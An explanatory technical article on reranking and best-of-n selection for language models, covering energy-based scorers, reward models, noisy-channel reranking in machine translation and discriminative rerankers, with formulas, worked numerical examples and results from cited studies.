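# Reranking and best-of-n selection with whole-output scorers and energy-based language models

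## Choosing one output from many with a separate scorer

Reranking can improve the text a language model produces without retraining it. The model writes several complete outputs for the same input, a second model scores each one as a whole, and the system returns the output with the best score. Speech recognisers and translation systems worked this way long before chat assistants existed. Developers now also use reranking for assistants, where the score predicts which answer people would prefer, and for computer code, where the score may come from running tests. Each input requires more computation, because the system generates n outputs instead of one and runs the second model on each. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on whether the set contains a better output and whether the second model can identify it.

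### Why a second reading can help

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the text so far, and the system draws one. The probability of a complete output $y$ for an input $x$ is the product of the steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Because the probabilities at each step add up to one, the probabilities of all complete outputs do too. In *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) call this local normalisation and credit it for much of the success of such models, since each step takes little computation. They also say that long passages lose coherence because the model chooses one token at a time without looking ahead.

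*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) gives an example of how a local choice can go wrong. The first token can be A, which has a single completion with probability 0.4, or B, which has three completions with probability 0.2 each. B is the more likely first token, at 0.6, but the most likely complete output begins with A. Comparing the finished outputs will find it, while a procedure that always takes the most likely next token will choose B and miss it.

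In that case the model's own probabilities were enough to find the answer, but the procedure didn't look far enough ahead. In other cases the probabilities themselves are hard to compute. The product formula can represent any distribution over texts, but, as Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, it doesn't guarantee that each step is easy to compute. Their example, taken from earlier work, is a text consisting of a large number followed by its prime factors. A program can easily produce such a text by picking the primes first and multiplying them. A model that must write from left to right, with no private memory, has to write the product first and then factor it, which nobody knows how to do efficiently for large numbers. Private working space removes this obstacle. Checking a finished text takes one multiplication.

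A scorer sees the whole output, so it can use the ending when it judges the beginning. Deng and colleagues could therefore build their scorer on networks that read text in both directions, which a left-to-right generator cannot use. This gives the scorer more evidence but doesn't guarantee that its scores are accurate. The scorer is usually another trained model with its own errors, and much of the research on reranking concerns what happens when a system selects outputs because of those errors.

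### Candidates, scorers and two selection rules

The *base model* is the language model that produces the candidates. Papers that draw on reinforcement learning call it the reference policy, and papers that draw on statistics call it the proposal distribution. A *scorer* is any model that assigns one number to a complete output, given the input. The most common kind today is the *reward model*, which is trained on preferences between outputs, collected from people or models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual construction, which replaces the final layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number. A set of unit tests that returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure also counts as a scorer, as does the base model itself if the score is the log of the product above.

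Candidates come from either an *n-best list* or *independent samples*. An n-best list holds the n highest-ranked outputs of a search procedure such as beam search, which extends several promising partial outputs in parallel. Its entries often differ by only a word or two. Independent samples come from running the base model n times with fresh randomness, so each follows the model's distribution and the same output can appear twice. *Reranking* means ordering a list of complete candidates by a scorer and returning the top one. *Best-of-n* is reranking applied to n independent samples. Papers use these terms loosely. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat "best-of-n", "rejection sampling" and "reranking" as names for one procedure. In statistics, however, rejection sampling means drawing outputs one at a time and accepting each with a probability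 that depends on its score, until one is accepted.

Instead of taking the highest-scoring candidate, a system can *resample* by picking one candidate at random, with probability proportional to exp(score). Suppose someone asks an assistant why steel ships float, the base model writes four answers, and a scorer rates them as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Answer | Score | exp(score) | Chance under resampling |
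|---|---|---|---|
| A: long and fluent, with one factual error | 2.0 | 7.39 | 61% |
| B: short and correct | 1.0 | 2.72 | 22% |
| C: correct but vague | 0.5 | 1.65 | 14% |
| D: off the subject | −1.0 | 0.37 | 3% |

Under the maximum rule, the system always returns A. Under resampling, it returns each answer with probability equal to its value in the third column divided by the column's total, about 12.1, so it returns A about three times in five.

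*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) connects the two rules by multiplying every score by a constant β before taking the exponential. With β = 2, A's chance rises to 84%, and as β grows without limit, resampling becomes best-of-n. With β = 0, every candidate has the same chance, which is equivalent to drawing one output from the base model and ignoring the scorer.

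The rules also behave differently as n grows. Under resampling with a fixed β, more candidates bring the distribution of the returned output closer to the base model's distribution with each output's probability multiplied by exp(β × score), then rescaled to add up to one. Deng and colleagues generate text this way because they trained their model to represent that distribution. Under best-of-n, each increase in n pushes the choice further towards whatever the scorer rates highest.

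### Energy, and the sum nobody has to compute

Part of the literature describes scorers in the vocabulary of physics. An *energy* $E(x,y)$ is a score with the sign reversed, so that lower means better or more probable. An energy-based model turns energies into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-E(x,y))}{Z(x)}$$

The denominator is the *partition function*, the sum of the numerator over every possible output:

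$$Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \exp(-E(x,y'))$$

A model that scores only finished outputs must sum over every possible output to turn its scores into probabilities, whereas an ordinary language model avoids this sum by normalising at every token. The sum is infeasible to compute. Deng and colleagues worked with a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and continuations of 40 tokens, which makes about $10^{188}$ possible outputs for a single input.

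Selection avoids the problem. For two candidates $y_1$ and $y_2$ with the same input, the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{p(y_1 \mid x)}{p(y_2 \mid x)} = \exp\big(E(x,y_2) - E(x,y_1)\big)$$

and $Z(x)$ has dropped out, since it depends on the input and not on the candidate. As Dai and Du note, choosing the output with the lowest energy makes sense even where the energies do not define a proper probability distribution at all. Resampling does use a total, but only over the n candidates in hand, like the 12.1 above. Adding 3 to every score in the table would multiply each entry in the third column by the same factor and leave every share as it was.

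Adding a constant to a reward model's scores for all outputs to one prompt also leaves its predictions unchanged. Developers usually train reward models on pairs of outputs, assuming that the probability of preferring one to the other depends only on the difference between their scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that the training data cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. Gao and colleagues therefore shift each reward model's scores so that the base model's average reward is zero before comparing the reward models.

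Choosing among candidates does not require the partition function $Z(x)$, but computing the probability an energy-based model assigns to a text requires it or an estimate of it. So does using a whole-output scorer to generate text token by token, because deciding how much to favour a particular next token would require averaging exp(score) over all the ways the text might continue from there. This is the practical reason for drawing complete outputs first and scoring them afterwards.

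This also means that a scorer can do well on a standard test and still choose badly. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts and compared its scores with reference ratings. The correlation was 0.47 across all responses but 0.27 within a prompt, where selection takes place. Most of the variation in both sets of ratings lay between prompts, so much of the overall correlation came from recognising which prompts tended to get good responses, which doesn't help in choosing among four answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 also used only about 20 distinct values, and two thirds of the comparisons between similar candidates ended in a tie.

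### Proxy reward, gold reward and the oracle

The score a system uses to choose an output is rarely what its builders care about. Gao and colleagues call this score the *proxy reward* and what the builders care about the *gold reward*. The gold reward might be a careful reader's judgement, or whether a program works. Since human judgements are expensive to collect in bulk, experimenters often use a larger reward model as the gold reward and train smaller ones to imitate it. The larger model is itself a substitute for human judgement, but experimenters can query it as often as they like.

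If the four answers about ships have gold rewards of 0.6 for A, 0.9 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.2 for D, an answer picked uniformly at random earns 0.55 on average. The maximum rule returns A and earns 0.60. Resampling earns 0.64 on average because it sometimes returns B. Resampling does better here only because the scorer ranked A above B, the best answer. If A and B swapped gold rewards, the maximum rule would earn 0.90 and resampling would earn 0.76 on average. The better rule therefore depends on how reliable the scorer's highest scores are.

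The *oracle* selector picks the candidate with the highest gold reward, here B with 0.90. Nobody can deploy it, because it requires knowing the gold rewards, but no scorer can beat it on the same candidates. Scorers can therefore be compared with it using what Landesberg calls recovery, which is the scorer's gain over a blind pick divided by the oracle's gain over the same pick. In the ship example, the maximum rule recovers 0.05 out of 0.35, or 14%. The GPT-5 judge recovered 21%.

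The gain an oracle could achieve over the default choice varies widely. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, drew five programs for each task in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and repeated this three times. The first program was correct in 72.3% of cases and at least one of the five in 84.1%, so perfect selection could add only 11.7 percentage points. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, it could add only 3.0 points, because all five attempts gave the same answer in 88% of cases. For translation, *Accurate Knowledge Distillation with n-best Reranking* (2023) reports that the best translation in the list beat the top-ranked one by almost 10 points of BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a human translation that runs from 0 to 100. That gap somewhat overstates the possible improvement, because an oracle that selects by BLEU also rewards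 accidental matches in wording, which a reader would not count as better translation.

### Three questions for every case

A scorer's ranking depends on what it learned from. A model trained to tell human writing from machine writing, one trained on people's preferences and one trained to predict translation quality can rank the same candidates differently, and each will have gaps where its training data were thin. The source of the signal matters even when no scorer is trained. Hu selected among the same LiveCodeBench programs with two sets of tests. Selecting with the tests published with the problems gained 8.1 points over taking the first program, while selecting with tests written by a language model gained 2.7. Having a language model read the programs and choose one gained 3.5 points. It corrected 199 cases but chose a wrong program in 98 where the first had been right.

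As n grows, the oracle's result cannot get worse, but the scorer's pick can, because every new candidate is another chance for a scoring error. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026), a study of speech recognition, separates two kinds of failure: either the best transcript is missing from the list, or it is present and the selector does not choose it. With 128 candidates per utterance, the oracle would have lowered the error rate by 2.49 percentage points, but the selection rule missed 2.01 of those points. Doubling the list improved the oracle by about another 0.28 points but did not recover any of the 2.01. When the scorer is a reward model, the gold reward may even fall as n grows while the proxy reward keeps rising, which is known as overoptimisation.

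How far does selection move the outputs from what the base model would have written? The usual measure is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For a base model $p$ and the distribution $q$ of outputs after selection, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

The KL divergence between selected outputs and the base model's outputs is the average, over the outputs that selection returns, of the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made each one. It is zero if selection changes nothing and grows as selection concentrates on outputs that the base model seldom writes. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats. Some papers use base 2 and report bits; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

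Suppose a base model can write only two outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Best-of-2 with a perfect scorer returns the bad one only if both draws are bad, so the good output's probability rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The KL divergence from the base model is then 0.75 × log 1.5 + 0.25 × log 0.5, or about 0.13 nats. For any base model and any scorer, the divergence under best-of-n is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats, which is 0.19 for n = 2. This divergence matters because a reward model is usually trained on outputs typical of some base model, and its scores are least reliable on the rare outputs that strong selection favours. However, KL divergence does not measure that danger directly. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which retrains the model against the scorer instead of selecting among its outputs, uses far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable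 improvement, so equal divergences under different methods need not mean equal amounts of optimisation.

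## Noisy-channel reranking in machine translation

Before translation researchers had scorers trained on human judgements of quality, they built one out of two models they already knew how to train. One is a translation model that runs backwards, from the output language into the input language. The other is an ordinary language model of the output language. For a source sentence $x$ and a candidate translation $y$, Bayes' rule combines them:

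$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)} \propto p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

Like the partition function, $p(x)$ is the same for every candidate and drops out of the ranking.

The noisy-channel approach takes its name from information theory. It treats a German sentence as an English sentence distorted by a noisy channel, and translation as recovering the original. *Tackling Sequence to Sequence Mapping Problems with Neural Networks* (2018) traces the proposal to Warren Weaver, in the early years of information theory, and its revival to Brown and colleagues in the 1990s. Papers call $p(x \mid y)$ the *channel model* and $p(y \mid x)$ the direct or forward model. The direct model is the ordinary translator, which is the base model here. One attraction of the approach is that its language model needs only text in the output language, which is far more plentiful than the pairs of translated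 sentences that the channel model needs.

If all three models were exact, reranking would not help, because $\log p(x \mid y) + \log p(y)$ would equal $\log p(y \mid x)$ plus a constant and would rank the candidates in the same order. Any improvement comes from differences between the models' errors.

### Explaining away

A translation model can often predict the next word from the words it has already written. After "hold consultations on next", the following word almost has to be "week" or "month", whatever the source contains. *The Neural Noisy Channel* (Yu, Blunsom and colleagues, 2016) describes the resulting failure, known as *explaining away*, in which highly predictive prefixes account for the next word so well that the model learns too little about how that word depends on the source. The model can then omit part of the source and still give every word it writes a high probability.

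One of their Chinese test sentences has the human translation "the two sides may conduct negotiations on this issue next week". Their base model translated it as "the two sides may hold consultations on next week", omitting "this issue". Their noisy-channel system translated it as "the two sides are likely to hold consultations on this issue next week".

The failure can be much worse on unfamiliar text. In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) trained a German–English model on medical documents and gave it a sentence meaning "But be subtle about it". It produced a fluent statement about pharmacokinetics in patients with renal impairment. In a small manual check, one annotator judged 35% of the model's translations of non-medical text to be at least partly fluent but inadequate, compared with 2% for medical text.

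The channel model works in the opposite direction, predicting the source from the finished translation. Because the source is fixed, it cannot skip any source words. Nothing in the shorter English sentence above suggests the Chinese words for "on this issue", so the model gives them a lower probability and $p(x \mid y)$ falls. Additions are harder to detect this way, because an invented clause at the end of a translation need not make the source less predictable. The penalty for them has to come mainly from the other two models, where each extra word lowers the probability.

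### The combined score and its weights

In practice the base model has already computed $p(y \mid x)$ while producing the list, so most systems keep it and add the other two terms with weights:

$$s(y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \lambda_1 \log p(x \mid y) + \lambda_2 \log p(y)$$

Ng, Yee and colleagues (2019), in *Facebook FAIR's WMT19 News Translation Task Submission*, chose the weights by random search. They drew values between 0 and 2, reranked a development set with each setting, and kept the setting whose selected translations scored best. They tuned a length penalty in the same search. A length correction is useful because each additional word lowers $\log p(y)$, so this term by itself favours short translations.

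The two English versions of the Chinese sentence show how the terms interact. The log probabilities below are invented.

| | A: "…hold consultations on next week" | B: "…hold consultations on this issue next week" |
|---|---|---|
| $\log p(y \mid x)$ | −6.0 | −7.5 |
| $\log p(x \mid y)$ | −14.0 | −9.0 |
| $\log p(y)$ | −24.0 | −26.0 |
| Combined, $\lambda_1 = 0.5$, $\lambda_2 = 0.3$ | −20.2 | −19.8 |

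The base model scores A 1.5 higher than B. Adding only the language model widens A's lead to 2.1, since A is shorter. The channel term favors B by 2.5, which reverses the order. With $\lambda_2$ at 0.3, B wins only if $\lambda_1$ exceeds 0.42, so a modest error in the weights would lead the reranker to select A, with its omission.

### BLEU

Nearly all the evidence on this method is in BLEU, the measure of overlap with a human reference translation, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002. For each length $k$ from 1 to 4, let $m_k$ be the share of the translation's $k$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, counting a repeated sequence no more often than the reference contains it. For a translation of $c$ words and a reference of $r$ words,

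$$\mathrm{BLEU} = 100 \times \min\big(1,\, e^{\,1 - r/c}\big) \times (m_1 m_2 m_3 m_4)^{1/4}$$

The middle factor penalises translations shorter than the reference. Researchers pool the counts over a whole test set, but the two sentences above illustrate the arithmetic. The reference has 11 words. A has 9 words and matching shares of 7/9, 4/8, 2/7 and 1/6. Its length factor is 0.80 and its score is 29.5. B has 13 words and matching shares of 8/13, 6/12, 4/11 and 2/10. It has no length penalty and scores 38.7. B is the better translation and gets the higher BLEU score, although neither version gets credit for "hold consultations", which means the same as the reference's "conduct negotiations". Test sets and ways of splitting text into words vary between papers, so score differences within one experiment are more informative than absolute scores.

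### Two predecessors

Early neural translation systems dropped the channel model. Li and Jurafsky (2016), in *Mutual Information and Diverse Decoding Improve Neural Machine Translation*, brought it back as a reranker. They trained the forward and backward translation models separately and used a beam width of 200, which produced about 2,500 candidates per sentence on their English–German development set. Their strongest base model scored 20.5 BLEU on English–German. Successively adding a length term, the channel model and a language model raised the score to 20.9, 21.8 and 22.1.

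The last improvement, to 22.6, came from diversifying the candidate list, whose entries had been nearly identical. Li and Jurafsky ranked the possible continuations of each partial translation and lowered each one's score by a penalty that grew with its rank, so the surviving candidates came from more varied partial translations.

Yu and colleagues wanted the channel model to guide the search itself. An ordinary channel model can score only complete translations, so they used one with a hidden alignment variable, which can score part of the source given part of the translation. They trained on 184,000 Chinese–English pairs and 4.3 million English sentences. The base model scored 23.33 BLEU with or without the language model. The channel and language models together scored 26.28, and all three scored 26.44. A standard attention-based translator trained on the same pairs reached 25.27, so more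 than half of the gain made up for a weak base model. Their experiments on summarising sentences are more informative about explaining away, because when they combined the base model with a language model alone, results got worse as they raised the language model's weight.

### Yee and colleagues: the effect of list size

In *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation*, Yee, Ng and colleagues (2019) dropped the special architecture and used standard Transformers, the network design behind most current language models, for both the base and channel models. They trained the channel model on complete sentence pairs with the languages swapped. They trained the language models on 193 million English and 260 million German news sentences, far more text than earlier work had used.

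They tested two ways of using the models. In *online decoding*, the search keeps five partial translations, the base model proposes ten next words for each, and the full combination of models scores these 50 partial translations and keeps the best five. The channel model therefore has to predict the whole source from an unfinished translation. On a German–English news test set from 2017, online decoding raised BLEU from 34.3 to 36.2. An ensemble that averages the predictions of two base models scored 35.3.

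The other way was to rerank complete candidates. The next table shows BLEU on the 2016 news set by the length of the n-best list. The "right-to-left" model, a common reranker at the time, is a translation model that generates the sentence from its last word to its first.

| Score | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1 | 39.2 | 39.3 | 39.2 |
| Ensemble of two base models | 40.1 | 40.2 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
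| Base + language model | 40.0 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| Base + channel | 39.7 | 40.0 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Base + right-to-left | 39.7 | 40.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 |
| Base + right-to-left + language model | 40.4 | 40.9 | 41.6 | 41.8 |
| Base + channel + language model | 40.8 | 41.5 | 42.8 | 43.2 |

The base model alone does not improve with a wider search, but the full combination gains 2.4 points between 5 and 100 candidates. The gain from doubling the number of candidates shrinks from 0.7 points between 5 and 10 to 0.4 points between 50 and 100.

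With 100 candidates, the full combination beats the base model by 4.0 points. The language model alone adds 1.5 points and the channel model alone adds 1.3, for a total of 2.8. The remaining 1.2 points appear only when both are present. Explaining away would predict this, since a language model can favour fluent translations more strongly when another term penalises those that drop content. The right-to-left rows support this reading. The right-to-left reranker is slightly better than the channel model without a language model (40.8 against 40.5), but the channel model leads by 1.4 points when a language model is added.

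Yee and colleagues also tuned their weights on the 2016 set, which may inflate these figures. On the 2017 set, with 50 candidates, the base model scored 34.5. Adding the channel model raised the score to 35.1, adding the language model raised it to 36.0, and adding both raised it to 37.7. In other settings, the gains over the base model were 2.1 points for English–German, 2.2 for a smaller German–English set of transcribed talks, and 1.2 for Chinese–English. The right-to-left reranker with a language model came within 0.2 points of that Chinese–English result, about the variation between training runs.

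With enough candidates, reranking did better than online decoding, even though online decoding can reach translations that never enter the base model's list. On the 2016 set, online decoding scored 41.0, about level with reranking five candidates and well below reranking 100. Yee and colleagues tested a likely cause by truncating the candidates before scoring them. Scoring longer stretches of the translation helped the combination with the channel model much more than it helped the alternatives, so a channel model is most useful for scoring whole outputs.

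### Competition systems, 2019 to 2021

WMT, the annual machine translation conference, runs a contest in which teams translate the same news articles. In 2019, Ng and colleagues entered four translation directions and reranked 50 candidates per sentence. Because they competed in both directions of each language pair, each forward model could also serve as the channel model for the opposite direction. They added reranking after *back-translation* (machine-translating target-language text into the source language to make extra training pairs), fine-tuning on news and ensembling, and it still raised BLEU by 0.9 to 1.5 points. Human judges ranked the system first in all four directions, but they rated the complete system, so the ranking does not measure reranking's contribution.

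*Facebook AI's WAT19 Myanmar-English Translation Task Submission* (2019) applied reranking every time the system decoded, including when it generated synthetic training data. Yu, Sartran and colleagues (2019) extended the method to whole documents in *Better Document-Level Machine Translation with Bayes' Rule*. Their base model supplied 50 candidates for each sentence, and a search looked for the sequence of sentences that scored highest under a document-level language model and a sentence-level channel model combined. This added 2.5 to 3.5 BLEU on four Chinese–English test sets. Most of the gain came from reranking each sentence separately, and document context contributed 0.2 to 0.5 BLEU.

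Ng and colleagues suspected that their smallest gain, into Russian, reflected a weaker language model trained on less text. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2020) found a sharper contrast in *Facebook AI's WMT20 News Translation Task Submission*, where reranking raised the Tamil-to-English score from 26.4 to 28.5 but the English-to-Tamil score only from 14.3 to 14.4. They attributed this to the Tamil language model, whose perplexity was 61.8, against 23.3 for the English one. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better.) Their other results only partly support this explanation. Reranking into Tamil gained 0.5 after they fine-tuned the translation models on news, and reranking with a better Tamil language model, with perplexity 40.6, gained 0.6 on a system trained with more data.

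By 2021 the gains from reranking had shrunk. Tran, Bhosale and colleagues (2021), in *Facebook AI's WMT21 News Translation Task Submission*, tried 1,000 random settings of the weights and gained an average of 0.5 BLEU into English and 0.2 out of it. Converting punctuation to each language's conventions added 1.7 BLEU out of English, which shows how sensitive BLEU is to punctuation as well as how small the reranking gain was. Reranking may have helped less because stronger base models leave fewer omissions to correct, though no experiment here tests this. This explanation is more plausible than that back-translation had already given the base models the same information as the language models, because Ng and colleagues had also back-translated the kind of news text on which they trained their language models, and they gained more.

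The method also does little for the worst hallucinations. Müller and colleagues tuned the weights on medical text and reranked 50 candidates. For a German–English system, BLEU rose from 61.4 to 62.7 on medical text but only from 11.7 to 11.8 on average in other domains. For German–Romansh, the gain was larger on unfamiliar blogs (1.8) than on familiar text (0.3). Tuning the weights on each new domain would have added another 0.5 to 1 point, so part of the problem was that the weights did not transfer well. They also suspected that the candidate lists lacked variety, and reranking cannot help when every candidate is unrelated to the source.

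### What the scoring costs

Reranking 100 candidates requires a wide beam search, then 100 passes through both the channel model and the language model. Scoring a finished sentence is faster than generating one because the model can process all the words in parallel. Online decoding takes much more computation, since the channel model must rescore the entire source at every step. *Language Models not just for Pre-training* (Bhosale, Yee and colleagues, 2020) reports that decoding one German–English test set took 20 seconds with the base model and 550 with the online noisy channel.

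They cut this to between 56 and 92 seconds by using smaller channel models, a reduced vocabulary and fewer proposals per step. The smallest channel model had 2.7 million parameters and scored only 10.0 BLEU when translating on its own, whereas the largest scored 38.0. When they were used as scorers in the fast system, the results were almost equal, at 40.2 and 40.3 respectively. Recognising that a translation does not match its source is evidently much easier than translating. The results were this close only with a beam of five; with wider beams the larger channel models did better, presumably because the search then found candidates with subtler errors.

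The search can also be done once, during training. Pang, He and Cho (2021), in *Amortized Noisy Channel Neural Machine Translation*, trained a network of the same size as the base model to produce what reranking would have selected, using a single greedy pass that takes the most likely word each time. Their reranker combined the base and channel models without a language model and used lists of 50 to 100 candidates. On one task, it translated 11 sentences per second, compared with about 1,050 for greedy decoding.

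Pang and colleagues compared three training methods. *Distillation* reranks the whole training set once and trains the new network on the selected translations. *Imitation learning* adjusts the network's word probabilities directly to improve the forward and backward scores. *Q-learning*, a reinforcement learning method, estimates the total future score that follows from each possible next word. On Romanian–English, greedy decoding from the base model scored 33.2 BLEU and the reranker scored 34.8. Distillation reached 34.0, Q-learning 34.3 and imitation learning 34.7. Imitation learning thus achieved about nine tenths of the reranker's gain at the speed of greedy decoding. Distilling ordinary beam-search output instead of reranked output gave only 33.2, so distillation's gain came from the reranker's selection rather than from retraining. Q-learning produced long repetitions on the longest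 sentences. Its channel reward arrives only after the last word, and they suspect that this made it hard to optimise.

The networks matched the reranker's translation quality but not its noisy-channel scores. With the weight of 0.5 that Pang and colleagues used for Romanian, the combined log probability averages about −25 for the reranker's choices, −30 for the base model's greedy output and −34 for the imitation learner, whose BLEU is higher than the greedy output's. Human reference translations average about −85. The noisy-channel score is thus a proxy in the sense defined earlier. It helps to choose among a base model's candidates, but it gives good human translations far lower scores than machine output because people word things less predictably.

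### What came after

*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of generation methods, lists noisy-channel reranking among the techniques that preceded large language models. Reranking is still used, mostly with scorers trained directly on human ratings of translation quality. *A Bayesian Optimization Approach to Machine Translation Reranking* (2024) describes these scorers as highly effective and reports that their results also improve with more candidates, although the results are skewed when the same metric both selects and evaluates the translations. Where scoring long lists takes too much computation for daily use, developers can train a model on the selected translations, much as Pang and colleagues did.

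The candidates now often come from large language models. Farinhas, Li and Martins (2024), in *Reranking Laws for Language Generation*, tested reranking on medical translations by TowerInstruct, a 13-billion-parameter model. Their analysis reverses the old noisy-channel metaphor by treating the generator as a sender that transmits the same message through several noisy channels, and the reranker as the receiver. They derive conditions under which the chance of returning an unacceptable translation falls to zero as the number of candidates grows, even when the reranker is imperfect and the candidates' errors are correlated.

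## Rerankers trained to predict translation quality

A noisy-channel reranker combines models trained for other tasks, and developers tune only its two or three weights for translation quality. *Discriminative reranking* trains the whole scorer for translation quality. Developers run the base model on source sentences that have human translations, grade each candidate against the human translation with a measure such as BLEU, and train a second model to predict the grades, or at least their order, from the source and the candidate. New sentences have no human translation, so the reranker uses the predicted grades instead.

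### Only the top of the list counts

Training rerankers to predict translation quality predates neural translation. In *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation*, Shen, Sarkar and Och (2004) reranked 1,000 candidates per sentence from a Chinese–English system. Their scorer was a weighted sum of hand-designed features, such as whether the parentheses in a translation match. They trained it on pairs of candidates for the same source sentence. Whenever the better candidate did not outscore the worse one by a required margin, the training procedure added the difference between their feature values to the weights.

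Shen and colleagues argued that reranking is neither a classification problem nor a regression problem. Two good translations can be worded differently, so there is no clean boundary between the best candidate and the rest. One of their methods therefore required only that candidates near the top outscore those near the bottom, and it ignored the middle. The order of the bad candidates doesn't matter, since the system returns only one translation. Their other method required a margin of $1/p - 1/q$ between the candidates ranked $p$ and $q$. The margin is 0.9 for ranks 1 and 10 but 0.014 for ranks 21 and 30, although both pairs are nine places apart.

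### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses

Later rerankers replaced the hand-designed features with large neural networks, but they face the same choice of what to penalise. Let $g_i$ be the grade of candidate $i$ and $s_i$ the scorer's output for it. A *pointwise* loss penalises the distance between each score and its grade:

$$\ell_{\text{point}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - g_i)^2$$

A *pairwise* loss penalises pairs in the wrong order, or in the right order by too little. Here $\alpha$ sets how large the margin must be:

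$$\ell_{\text{pair}} = \sum_{i,j:\; g_i > g_j} \max\big(0,\; \alpha(g_i - g_j) - (s_i - s_j)\big)$$

A *listwise* loss turns the grades and the scores of a whole list into two probability distributions and penalises the mismatch:

$$\ell_{\text{list}} = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{g_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{g_j/T}}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how much of the target $q$ falls on the best candidate. As $T$ approaches zero, all of it does.

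The losses can disagree about which of two scorers is better. Suppose three candidates have grades of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.20. Scorer P gives them 0.45, 0.50 and 0.20, and scorer Q gives them 0.80, 0.70 and 0.30. (The numbers are invented. The pairwise loss uses $\alpha = 1$. The listwise loss uses $T = 0.5$ and rescales the grades so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0.)

| | Scorer P | Scorer Q |
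|---|---|---|
| Pointwise loss | 0.002 | 0.054 |
| Pairwise loss | 0.15 | 0 |
| Listwise loss | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Grade of the returned candidate | 0.45 | 0.50 |

P returns the wrong candidate even though its scores are all within 0.05 of the grades, while Q overestimates all three grades and returns the right one. Adding a constant to every score for one source changes a pointwise loss but not the pairwise or listwise losses. A pointwise loss therefore also rewards the scorer for learning which source sentences are easy to translate, which is of little help in selection, as with Landesberg's GPT-5 judge.

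### A listwise reranker for neural translation

Lee, Auli and Ranzato (2021), in *Discriminative Reranking for Neural Machine Translation*, used the listwise loss on 50-best lists. Their scorer started from XLM-R, a 270-million-parameter network pretrained to fill in masked words in text from 100 languages. The scorer reads the source and one candidate together and outputs a single number. Before computing the targets, they rescaled the BLEU grades in each list to run from 0 to 1. This steadies training, but a list whose candidates differ by one BLEU point then produces as wide a spread of targets as one whose candidates differ by 40.

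The reranker was at risk of overfitting because it gets only one training signal per source sentence, while a translation model gets one per word. The German–English data had only 326,000 sentence pairs. The two remedies were to start from a pretrained network and to add back-translated pairs made from millions of news sentences.

The table gives test BLEU. The discriminative score includes the base model's log probability as a weighted term, and the oracle selects by BLEU.

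| | Beam search | Noisy channel | Discriminative | Both | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 27.7 | 30.9 | 31.5 | 31.8 | 37.4 |
| English–German | 26.6 | 29.1 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 35.9 |
| Russian–English | 34.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 37.3 | 47.0 |
| English–Tamil | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 9.5 |

The trained discriminative reranker performs about as well as the noisy channel and needs roughly half the scoring computation, because it makes one pass over each candidate instead of two. Combining the two methods improves results a little more, so their errors differ somewhat. The discriminative reranker closes 39% of the gap between beam search and the oracle on German–English, but only 11% on English–Tamil, where the base model is very weak.

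A reranker trained on BLEU might improve only BLEU scores. To check, Lee and colleagues trained a second German–English reranker on TER, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, so lower is better. Beam search had a TER of 58.0, the TER-trained reranker 53.5, and the BLEU-trained reranker 54.1. Training on BLEU therefore achieved most of the TER improvement that training on TER did. This is a weak test, however, because BLEU and TER both count matching words.

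Human ratings are stronger evidence. Raters compared translations of 750 German sentences, and Lee and colleagues counted differences of less than five points out of 100 as ties. The combined reranker beat beam search on 149 sentences and lost on 82, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. It beat the noisy channel alone on 123 sentences and lost on 108, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

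### Energies ordered by BLEU

*Energy-Based Reranking* (Bhattacharyya, Rooshenas and colleagues, 2020) started from the gap between the base model's beam-search output and its best samples. On IWSLT'14 German–English, a set of transcribed talks, beam search scored 33.87 BLEU, while an oracle that picked the best of 100 samples for each sentence scored 67.54. The base model could evidently produce translations much closer to the reference than those beam search returned.

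That gap of almost 34 points is far wider than the roughly 10-point gap in Lee and colleagues' German–English lists. The comparison is loose because the test sets differ, but independent samples do vary more than the candidates in a beam-search list, so an oracle that selects by BLEU also has more accidental matches in wording to choose from.

Their scorer outputs an energy, for which lower is better, and they trained it with a pairwise loss on samples from the base model. For two samples $y_h$ and $y_l$ of the same source, where $y_h$ has the higher BLEU,

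$$\ell = \max\big(0,\; \alpha\,(g_h - g_l) + E(y_h) - E(y_l)\big)$$

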